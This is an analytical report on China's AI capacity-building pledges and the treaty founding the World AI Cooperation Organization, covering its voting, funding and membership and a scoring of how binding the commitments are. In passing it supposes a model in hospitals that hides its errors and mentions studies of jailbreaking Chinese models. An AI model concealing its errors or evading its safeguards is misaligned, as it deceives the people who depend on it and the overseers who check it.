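They propose an "inclusive safety cooperation mechanism" for developing countries, with training in safety assessment, shared tools, joint research and prompt warnings about threats. The weak-link argument supports this part of their programme best. However, their examples of tools to develop are for making local government algorithms more transparent and detecting election disinformation, which are useful but not aimed at catastrophic risk.

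### The resolution and the plan of 2024

The main UN text on the subject is the General Assembly's resolution of 1 July 2024 on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China proposed it, 143 states co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. This support was very broad, especially compared with the later vote on the UN's scientific panel, but it was also fairly easy to give, because a resolution of this kind does not oblige any state to pay for anything. China and Zambia then founded a Group of Friends to promote AI capacity building, according to a summary by the United Nations (2025).

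China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a national plan in New York in September 2024. *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang Yi, 2024) describes it as "10 major actions" to meet the hopes of developing countries in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data, and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Safety comes last in both the list of areas and the list of actions.

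The actions are cautiously worded. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, nine of the ten begin by stating that China or its government "is ready to" do something, such as building joint laboratories or sharing language data. In the other, China promises short and medium-term training programmes without giving a number. Only one action has both a number and a date, committing the government to ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

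In the final action, China offers to share policies and technical practices for testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI, and to deal jointly with the risks. This offer deserves more attention than its position suggests, because a country that wanted to stop being a weak link would need such help. It would also need to know how many evaluators China will train and when, but the government left out these details.

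### Ten workshops by the end of 2025

China had already held a workshop with the UN in Shanghai on 3–6 September 2024, which the city's economy and information commission (SHEITC) describes in *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening, and nearly 40 countries took part. The ten that the plan promises are in addition to this workshop.

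The second workshop took place at Tsinghua University in May 2025. Over six days, it brought together officials and experts from 34 countries and international organisations, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *Foreign officials impressed by China's AI advances at Beijing workshop* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, opened it by asking countries to uphold the vision of a community with a shared future, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025).

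The third workshop was held in Shanghai on 20 October. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) calls it "a concrete step" in carrying out the resolution and the plan. The ministry's numbered series therefore accounted for two of the ten promised events, with ten weeks left before the deadline.

Other courses may also count. In June 2025, China and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) trained 39 people from 28 countries in Shanghai, according to China's delegation to the OPCW. The subjects included uses of AI in chemistry and experience in governing AI. If the government counts this course, the total rises to three. The promise covered "workshops and seminars", so courses run by other ministries could bring the total closer to ten.

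No public tally seems to show whether China reached ten events. Yao and colleagues, who list Chinese achievements at length in July 2026, describe the third workshop but do not claim that China reached that number. China probably fell short, though the evidence doesn't prove it. The government could resolve the question by publishing a list of the events with their dates and subjects.

### Xi's pledges of July 2026

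At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses, build AI application centres with six groups of countries, and bring its MAZU weather-warning system into use in 30 countries.

The training pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of some 130 developing countries. Xi did not specify how long the courses will last. If they last six days, like the recent workshops, each country will receive about 46 person-days of training a year, less than three months of one official's working time.

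The pledge is a big increase over earlier training. The third workshop had 38 trainees, so filling 1,000 places a year would take about 26 workshops of that size. The pledge is still small compared with the need. The Chinese company Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young Peruvians, four times as many people as Xi's pledge covers worldwide. Much depends on who attends, because eight officials who go home and write their country's rules for reporting AI incidents could achieve more than thousands of people who learn to use a chatbot.

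China will build centres with six groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Their memberships overlap, with Egypt belonging to three, but most Pacific island states belong to none. Xi gave no budgets or locations. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's centre is further along because a forum in China has already published a plan for it covering digital infrastructure, industrial cooperation and training, according to Yao and colleagues.

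MAZU, a system that warns people of dangerous weather, is named after a sea goddess who protects sailors. By April 2026, China had installed it in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands. If those seven count towards the target of 30 countries, China has to add 23 more in five years. But more than 40 countries were already using the system through the cloud, so if cloud access counts as "use", China had met the target before Xi announced it.

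Earlier storm warnings can save many lives, and this is probably the most useful of the three pledges for ordinary people. But using AI to protect people from the weather doesn't protect them from AI, and a government that installs MAZU learns little about how to investigate a dangerous model.

### How much of the training is about safety

Xi did not reserve any of the 5,000 places for safety, so earlier courses are the best guide to how much safety training participants will get. Yao and colleagues report that the third workshop covered inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial applications and education. Safety may have come up under governance or ethics, but it was not a separate subject. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) describes a six-day programme that included cultural activities and visits to robotics centres,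 universities and medical institutions. Such a programme shows officials AI systems they might buy, but leaves little time to practise testing them.

The newer plans are mixed on whether capacity building is a safety measure. In July 2026 Chinese officials released a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) singles out data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent. A separate plan on AI ethics, released on the day of Xi's speech, does call for cooperation on managing risks and building the capacity to govern AI, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

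Two projects fit the weak-link argument far better than a tour of a robotics centre does. The most relevant project is an AI safety network in Southeast Asia, which ministers from China and ASEAN countries have agreed to promote. Yao and colleagues say it covers assessing algorithms, giving early warning about risky models, detecting deepfakes and responding to emergencies. The course with the chemical weapons organisation is also promising, because its students were learning about AI in a field where misuse could kill many people.

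If a tenth of the 5,000 places went to people who will test models or respond to incidents, China would train 100 such specialists a year. That is a modest number, but many developing countries have very few such specialists. China could commit to this without an international agreement, and doing so would show that the government takes the safety argument seriously.

### What recipients say and what they choose

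Participants speak well of the workshops. Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry said in October 2025 that China had held three workshops within about 15 months of the resolution, which he called "remarkably fast", and added that "this is not just talk". Dmitry Barovik, a mathematician from Belarus, praised China as "open for everybody". Both were guests at the workshop and were quoted on the Shanghai government's website, so their comments are weak evidence of what participants think in private. Saleh had also visited China in May, the month of the second workshop, so he may have attended that one too. If officials attend more than one course, fewer than 5,000 people will fill the 5,000 places.

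Saleh hoped above all to strengthen cooperation between Egypt and China, and Barovik was struck by how many Chinese companies can build a large language model. Neither spoke about preventing accidents or misuse in the remarks the city published. According to *AI for all* (Bi, 2025), the guests at a session three days later included officials from Indonesia, Pakistan, Zambia, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Countries with such different economies probably want different things from the training.

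The technology recipients choose to use is better evidence of demand than what they say to their hosts. A Ugandan team built Sunflower, a model that handles 31 Ugandan languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Laos worked with China through a joint centre to develop a national model trained on Lao text. Singapore, which can afford alternatives, replaced a model from the American company Meta with Qwen as the basis for its Southeast Asian language model. These examples come from Yao and colleagues, who were looking for successes, but they show that Chinese models meet a real demand.

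In their own policies, developing countries aim to adopt AI without depending on a foreign supplier, whether American or Chinese. The African Union's 2024 strategy emphasises technological sovereignty, and Brazil's plan, with a budget of about $4 billion over four years, rejects "digital colonialism".

### Dependence on Chinese technology

The obvious objection to Chinese aid is that it will create that kind of dependence. Larry Catá Backer, an American law professor, sees the 2024 plan as a project for China to lead. His *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) places China "at the core of this international system" and compares the infrastructure proposals in the 2025 action plan to the Belt and Road programme. He infers much of this from the plans' wording, which does not show that any recipient has lost its freedom to choose.

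Yao and colleagues explain how a country could become dependent on one supplier. Once it has built its services on that supplier's chips, cloud and models, switching means moving its data, retraining its staff and perhaps breaking contracts. Their argument is mainly about Western companies, but it applies equally to Chinese ones. They warn that aid limited to equipment, access to platforms or short courses may fail to pass on real skills, and they want China to avoid "new forms of technological dependency". Most of the government workshops so far have been short courses.

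Yao and colleagues describe Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign" AI system at every level, from hardware to applications. The Malaysian company that operates the infrastructure uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Malaysia can keep its data in the country and run the models without anyone's permission, but it will still need new chips from a foreign supplier.

The risk depends on what a country receives. A country can keep using an open-weight model it has downloaded whatever the Chinese government later decides, but a cloud service is easier to withdraw, and China's proposed export controls could affect access to future models. Yao and colleagues recommend that Chinese projects be open to all willing countries and free of clauses that tie recipients to one technical system. These conditions are sensible, but they are not binding unless contracts include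 them.

The best reply to the objection is that many recipients have no affordable alternative. Without a free model to build on, the Ugandan team might have had to pay much more to serve speakers of 31 languages, or leave most of them out. Dependence on China may also replace dependence on the United States, and a country with two possible suppliers can bargain with both. This is a convincing reason to accept a Chinese model today, but a less convincing one to accept a long contract that makes it hard to take up a better offer later.

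Dependence on one country also affects safety. If a health ministry's staff learned to test AI from Chinese experts, use Chinese testing tools and rely on a Chinese company to run their systems, they will find it hard to discover flaws the company missed or report flaws it would prefer to hide. The same would be true of an American supplier. Even if countries recognise each other's safety tests, as China's 2025 action plan proposes, a country that cannot run the tests itself can only accept the results. Training from more than one country, or through the UN, would give its officials a way to check them.

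## The World AI Cooperation Organization and what its treaty requires

An international organisation could offer such training without tying a country to one supplier, and China has founded one that is meant to focus on capacity building. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and governments signed its founding treaty there on 16 July 2026. This took less than a year, probably partly because the treaty requires very little of its members.

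Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the treaty's main articles in an August 2026 legal commentary.

### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Three are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", and narrow the AI divide by making the technology easier to obtain. The other is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The clause on risks is broad enough to cover loss of control, online fraud and lost jobs, and it does not rank them.

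Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI, a limit it shares with the UN's scientific panel. The same article lists WAICO's functions:

- running a platform that matches members who need AI with members who can supply it;
- cooperating on capacity building;
- coordinating members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
- supporting joint science and open-source development;
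- promoting global governance of AI and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework";
- working with other international organisations.

Safety could be part of several of these, especially the work on rules and standards, and managing risk is one of WAICO's purposes. But *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, does not include managing risk among the organisation's three work priorities, which it lists as capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN.

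### How the Council votes

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary session, taking fair geographical distribution into account. Magliveras notes that the treaty gives no details of the chair's powers, which the Council's rules of procedure will presumably settle.

Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and the Council decides by consensus. If members have made every effort and still cannot agree, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. If the 29 original signatories were the members, 20 would make a quorum. If only those 20 attended and all of them voted, 14 votes would carry a decision.

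| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Fewer than half the members can therefore decide for all of them once membership has grown. Even fewer are needed if the Council, like the UN General Assembly, does not count abstentions as votes. With 20 members present and five abstaining, ten votes would be enough.

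This rule is better for a safety body than pure consensus, because a government whose conduct was in question could not block a decision alone. If all 38 current signatories joined and voted, 13 would be needed to stop a proposal. In Magliveras's account, China has no veto or extra votes. It will still have other kinds of influence as the host country and founder.

The rule is awkward at the start, because the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, any two could meet and take decisions, and if all three attended, two could outvote the third. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement.

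The problem could outlast those first months. An early Council might adopt the financial regulations and the rules of procedure, and countries that ratified later would have to accept them or gather enough votes to change them. The first members could avoid this by adopting only temporary rules until, say, 20 countries had joined.

### Who pays

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets. The scale is to follow each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may also reflect the country's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed members. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model.

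A class system assigns each country a number of units, and each pays a share of the budget in proportion to its units. Suppose WAICO had a budget of $20 million and 38 members, with one in a class of 40 units and the other 37 averaging 2 units each. That makes 114 units at about $175,000 each. The largest contributor would pay about $7 million, or 35 per cent of the budget, and the others would pay about $350,000 on average. Such a scale would keep contributions low for poor countries but make the Secretariat depend heavily on one government.

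WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, which must not distort the organisation's purposes or functions. WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

These sources could give WAICO more money than its poorer members can afford to contribute, but they also create conflicts of interest. A company that sells AI models could help fund the organisation that runs the platform it uses to find buyers. If the Secretariat earned money from the resulting projects, it would have a reason to want more of them. These conflicts would matter little if WAICO only arranged training, but they would be serious if it ever had to decide whether one of that company's models was safe. The condition against distorting WAICO's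 functions is the main protection, and its value depends on how strictly the Council applies it.

### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to every state and states no criteria, but the Council has to approve applications. China's commerce ministry has proposed easing exports of controlled AI technology to WAICO members, so a country that the Council turned away could also miss out on easier access to that technology.

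The Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC, so the United States could in theory attend without joining. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies or campaign groups, though companies may give money.

A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice. It would still have to pay what it owes, but it would no longer be bound by most future rules.

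The threshold of three ratifications is very low. The Paris Agreement on climate needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. Thresholds like that protect the first countries to join from bearing costs while their competitors stay outside. WAICO hardly needs such protection, because a country that joins early gives up no advantage. A treaty that limited frontier models would need a threshold that required both the United States and China to ratify.

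### What members have to do

The clearest duties in Magliveras's account are to pay the annual contribution, give notice before leaving and settle any debts. Members also accept that others can outvote them. Everything else he describes is a purpose of the organisation or a kind of work it may do. A member that never shared a dataset, trained a foreign official or opened a model to outsiders does not appear to breach any article.

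None of the articles he discusses requires members to test AI models, report incidents, admit inspectors or restrain their developers, and SESEC's summary of the treaty mentions no such duty. The treaty is very unlikely to contain an inspection regime, since a lawyer who examined even the rules on quorum and postal contribution classes would hardly have left it out.

Kenya and Brazil both signed the treaty in July, but nothing in these articles would oblige China to warn them if a Chinese developer discovered that a model running in their hospitals had begun to hide its errors. The notification channel between Washington and Beijing would not help them either.

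Magliveras thinks that WAICO might produce hard law, perhaps as legally binding principles and guidelines, without another treaty, which could allow the Council to create such a duty later. This is possible but doubtful, because international organisations generally have only the powers that their members give them, and the functions in Article 3 are about coordinating, encouraging and sharing. A government that disliked a new reporting rule could argue that it had never agreed to let the Council impose one.

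The Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could ask one to define a serious AI incident and another to run a voluntary reporting system. Members could use the same definition in their national laws. None of this would require amending the treaty, though each government could still choose not to report incidents.

### Members, absentees and ratifications

Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that six more signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and Georgia. Tanzania and Dominica brought the total to 37 by early August. SESEC counts 16 of these countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean,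 and three in Europe.

The 37 do not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Singapore and Egypt, which both have ties to Chinese AI, are missing too.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China and Russia account for much of both. China is the only member with companies close to the frontier, which matters more for catastrophic risk than territory or population. A strict WAICO rule on frontier development would apply mainly to China and would not cover American developers, who have far more computing power.

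Magliveras suggests that the European Union and others will not join because they already have their own AI rules. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Kazakhstan signed in July 2026 after its own AI law came into force in January. The United States more likely stayed out because it objects to global governance of AI.

China calls all the signatories "founding members", but a country usually has to ratify a treaty of this kind, or consent in some equivalent way, to become a full party to it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the treaty on 6 November. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that there were 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the treaty on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state news channel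 Vesti.

Two of the three countries needed to bring the treaty into force have approved it, if Russia's acceptance counts the same as ratification. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a third approval or of the treaty's entry into force. WAICO exists as a signed agreement and a project in Shanghai, but it probably has no Council yet. Until it has one, nobody can set the scale of contributions, so members owe nothing. SESEC reported after the summer signings that the leadership was still unsettled, and WAICO still seems to have no budget or secretary-general.

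In a November statement, the foreign ministry promised to get the organisation working, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not mention safety or risk.

### A supplement to the UN

On paper, WAICO has a close relationship with the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's cooperation is to follow the Charter's principles. One of WAICO's priorities is to help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

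WAICO follows the UN Charter but, like many organisations, does not belong to the UN. The General Assembly did not create it and cannot give it instructions, and it has its own Council, members and funding. It borrows its payment classes from the Universal Postal Union, which is a UN agency.

The Chinese government proposed the planned organisation as a supplement to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). This fits the argument that the UN should be the "main channel", which allows for other bodies. The two could share the work, since a permanent secretariat could train officials all year, which the UN's short annual Dialogue cannot do.

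António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the launch the next day, which gave this reading some support. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that no handful of countries or companies could govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

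His presence was a diplomatic success for Beijing, but he spoke cautiously. He linked WAICO to a Chinese initiative and, in the remarks that the Chinese state news agency reported, did not call it part of the UN's work. Less than two weeks earlier, he had used the same image of a seat at the table to praise the UN Dialogue in Geneva, which delegations from 163 member states attended. WAICO had 29 signatories when he spoke about it, far short of the participation he had praised in Geneva.

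### A rival to the UN

SESEC sees WAICO as the product of a Chinese effort to build an "alternative governance architecture" instead of accepting existing rules. It points out that WAICO will complement a World Data Organization in Beijing. It also calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of principles adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. WAICO therefore competes more closely with the OECD than with the UN, since WAICO and the OECD both want to shape the standards that other countries adopt.

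Magliveras expects more direct competition with the UN. He describes the UN as "in tatters" and thinks newcomers will naturally try to take over a role it should have filled. WAICO might also gain influence inside the UN. He asks how the UN could leave WAICO out if it produced real rules while the Dialogue produced summaries. He also suggests that WAICO's work could become a cornerstone of any legal instrument the UN asked its scientific panel to draft.

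The panel could not take on that task under its present mandate, which bars its reports from prescribing policy. The General Assembly would first have to change the mandate, and WAICO's 38 signatories have only about a fifth of its 193 votes. China already works in the Assembly with the Group of 77, a much larger bloc. WAICO would be more useful for preparing a common text, which members could then present in New York or Geneva as already accepted by dozens of countries.

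Kazakhstan's choices are better evidence against a complete split into rival camps. In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, Assel Bitabar explains that the country joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, three weeks before it signed the WAICO treaty. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence to launch the first. Its two main Kazakh-language models use weights published by Meta. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev still sat beside Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership in creating WAICO.

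So membership does not commit a country to Chinese technology. Governments can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, but Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that had joined WAICO by October 2026.

The treaty's wording suggests that WAICO will supplement the UN's work, though it leaves WAICO free to become a rival. The outcome will depend largely on where members take their first serious work. For example, a WAICO group could write a definition of an AI incident and offer it to the UN Dialogue for changes, which would give non-members a part in the result. But if WAICO made the definition a condition of using its matching platform, non-members would have to accept a text they had not discussed, which is the complaint Chinese scholars make about Western clubs.

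### A stronger organisation

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an academic blog about international law, proposes a stronger organisation that could monitor compliance. It would differ greatly from WAICO, because members would first have to accept a specific duty that could be checked, such as testing models above a certain level of capability or reporting a dangerous failure within three days.

The organisation would then need information. The cheapest method is for governments to report on themselves, but this is better at revealing careless breaches than concealed ones. Independent evaluators could repeat the tests if developers gave them access, and inspectors could visit data centres if governments agreed. Someone would also have to decide whether a member had broken the rule and what the consequences should be. WAICO's Council could currently discuss all this, but members have not promised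 to supply the information or accept the decision.

WAICO would lose some of its members if it had stronger powers. Many of the 38 governments that signed its treaty guard their sovereignty closely, and the treaty they signed allows no inspections. A country with no frontier developer would lose little by accepting inspections of frontier laboratories, but China would be opening its own companies to inspection while American companies remained outside, and it could reasonably refuse. The United States would face the same problem in an organisation that China had not joined.

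One way around this problem is a separate protocol, open to non-members, for countries that host frontier developers. It could be written to take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, and the rest of WAICO could continue its training programs in the meantime. Nuclear diplomacy offers a partial model, since many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access than their original agreements did.

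Incident reporting would be easier to start with, because a country loses less by sharing a warning than by halting a model. China could publicly promise the Secretariat that it will report serious failures in Chinese models that other members use. This promise would not require a treaty amendment or an American signature, and it would give Kenya and Brazil the warning that the treaty does not promise them.

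## Testing whether the framings carry commitments

If China promised to report serious failures in its models to WAICO's members, the promise would mean little until somebody settled which failures count, how soon a warning is due and who would notice if none came. The same is true of the documents in which the Chinese government speaks of public goods and a shared future. Seven questions help to tell a commitment from a good intention:

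1. Whom does the promise bind?
2. What do they have to do?
3. How much of it?
4. By when?
5. With what money?
6. Who checks?
7. What does keeping the promise cost the promiser?

A promise to "strengthen cooperation on AI safety" answers none of these. If China's industry ministry instead promised to test every Chinese model above a stated size for its ability to help make biological weapons, starting in January 2028, with a published budget and foreign observers present, that promise would answer all seven. China would have to accept delayed releases and perhaps the loss of some secrets.

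### What cost reveals about a promise

A government's willingness to make sacrifices is the best sign that it is sincere, because a government that doesn't mean what it says will not give up much to say it. Suppose one government fears an AI catastrophe and values a safety measure at 10, while another values it at only 2. Both will sign a declaration that requires a sacrifice of 1, so their signatures don't show which government is worried. If the measure requires a sacrifice of 5, only the worried government will accept it.

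The American political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a commitment credible: sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs by spending money in advance, for instance on a testing laboratory. It ties its hands by taking steps that would hurt it later if it broke its word, for instance by admitting inspectors who would publish any breach.

China's approval of the WAICO treaty is weak evidence of commitment, because a government with no interest in AI safety could have ratified it just as quickly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that ratifying first showed "sincere willingness and firm commitment", and the legislature's decision is a single sentence with no conditions. But the clearest duty China took on was to pay an annual contribution, and in return it hosts the organisation. State television presented the light obligations as an attraction,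 reporting in July that joining would not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

Judging promises by their cost can also mislead, because a costly promise may bring returns that offset the cost. If the measure that costs 5 also brings 4 in sales or influence, the indifferent government gets 6 in all and will accept it. Chinese aid may bring such returns, since training officials on Chinese systems may win customers for Chinese companies. Only the cost left after subtracting these returns is evidence of sincerity.

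Refusing a burdensome promise is weaker evidence of a government's priorities than making one. If the burden of a measure is 12, even the worried government will turn it down. Restraint in frontier AI development can be that burdensome for a country acting alone, because it may fall behind its rival without making anyone much safer. The failure of China or the United States to offer such restraint unilaterally is therefore weak evidence of indifference.

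Some promises are worth accepting even though they are so easy to make that they leave the promiser's motives uncertain. A telephone line for warnings, for example, takes almost no effort to set up and might prevent a war.

### Scoring the documents

The table gives 1 for a clear answer, ½ for a partial one and 0 for none. For cost, a promise scores ½ if it requires money or staff time, and 1 if it requires giving up sales, power or freedom of action. Each cell lists the score for promises about development first, then the score for promises about preventing catastrophe.

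| Document | Whom? | What? | How much? | By when? | Money? | Who checks? | Cost? | Total out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | 0 / 0 | ½ / ½ | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | ½ / ½ |
| 2024 UN resolution | 0 / 0 | ½ / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | ½ / 0 |
| 2024 capacity-building plan | 1 / ½ | 1 / ½ | ½ / 0 | ½ / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | ½ / 0 | 3½ / 1 |
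| 2025 Action Plan | 0 / 0 | ½ / ½ | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | ½ / ½ |
| WAICO treaty | 1 / 0 | ½ / ½ | ½ / 0 | ½ / 0 | ½ / 0 | ½ / 0 | ½ / 0 | 4 / ½ |
| Xi's 2026 pledges | 1 / 0 | 1 / ½ | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | ½ / 0 | 4½ / ½ |

Development promises score 13½ out of a possible 42, and promises to prevent catastrophe score 3. These are rough judgements, and another reader might move several of them by half a point, but even doubling every score for catastrophe prevention would raise the total only to 6. The scores measure only how firm a promise is, so they don't reflect that a vague promise to prevent a catastrophe would, if kept, do far more good than ten workshops.

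The contrast between development and risk is sharpest in Xi's July 2026 speech. His development pledges include numbers and a five-year deadline, but they have no budget and assign nobody to report on progress. The passage on risk contains no number, date or sum of money. Xi ends it by opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI, presumably a complaint about American export controls.

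The WAICO treaty gets its 4 points for development mainly because members will owe annual dues and the Council can see who has paid, but these provisions don't guarantee any training courses. It gets half a point for including addressing AI risks among the organisation's purposes, though Magliveras describes no article that makes this a duty.

The 2024 resolution affirms that all nations should have equal opportunities in non-military AI, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *Artificial Intelligence Digital Public Infrastructure and Digital Governance* (2026). No government could visibly break a principle like that. The 2024 plan scores highest for catastrophe prevention because in it China itself offers to share its methods of testing and regulating AI. The government's list of safety measures grew much longer between 2023 and 2025, but the score stayed at ½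 because no particular country has to carry out any of them.

### Why development promises are firmer

Development promises are easier to count than safety promises. Governments can count the officials who attend a course, but nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring progress in preventing loss of control over AI. This explains only part of the gap, because governments could also count the models they test, the inspectors they admit or the hours they take to report an accident.

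China can also keep its development promises alone and gain influence by doing so, but a sensible government would want a matching promise from its rival before promising to hold back dangerous models. The countries whose support China seeks also seem to care more about development, judging by governments' submissions before the UN's Geneva meeting.

The need for a matching promise is the best excuse for the low safety scores, but it doesn't apply to steps that China could take without American consent. China could publish its own definition of a serious AI incident, or the results of its dangerous-capability tests with the details useful to attackers removed. Neither step would burden Chinese developers much, so a worried government would have good reason to start with steps like these.

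### What China requires of its own developers

The Chinese government doesn't need other countries' agreement to regulate its own companies, so its conduct at home is better evidence of commitment than its diplomacy. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety and calls the body a research network. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its experts include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

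Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Some of its members have evaluated models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Tests by such members include checks of whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear. It is also unclear whether the network has started testing models itself since June 2025.

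Singer and colleagues suggested judging the network's influence by whether concrete commitments followed at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. That conference's main document, the Action Plan, scores ½ for catastrophe prevention. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair's statement from the following year's conference urged countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models. A chair's statement is not binding, and China could have started by strengthening safeguards among its own developers.

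Chinese regulators can write firm rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a standard called TC260-003, which requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information, they may not use that source. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to make a model produce forbidden content. Under separate rules from 2023, any model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch.

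The data standard answers most of the seven questions. It specifies the developers, the task and the amount, and it imposes real costs on Chinese companies. Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that China has so far treated model safety primarily as a matter of regime security. A list of banned content is easier to write than a threshold for loss of control, since specialists still disagree about how to measure it. But the standard shows that Beijing will burden its AI industry when it considers the purpose important enough.

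The duties that concern catastrophic risks are lighter. Xiaomeng Lu called them "modest" in the July 2026 DigiChina forum. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The most concrete step since then appears to be October's draft export controls, which would not stop a Chinese laboratory from developing the restricted technology.

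China has accepted at least one clear restraint on military AI. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody checks whether the two countries comply, and the agreement probably required little sacrifice, since neither government is likely to have wanted to give AI that control. But it shows that a political statement can specify which countries it covers and what AI must not do without being a treaty.

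No comparable restraint seems to apply to what a Chinese company may build. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 around the opening of the conference at which Xi warned about loss of control, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. The timing doesn't prove the release was dangerous, but there are grounds for concern about Chinese safeguards in general. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" (get to ignore their safeguards) than comparable Western ones.

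### Sincere concern

China's talk of shared safety may reflect real fear. The best evidence is that a small group of Chinese scientists began raising the subject in the late 2010s, when it offered little diplomatic advantage. Singer and colleagues believe the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe. Senior officials have used similar language. In January 2025, according to MIRI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned an audience in Davos that "reckless competition" over AI could produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

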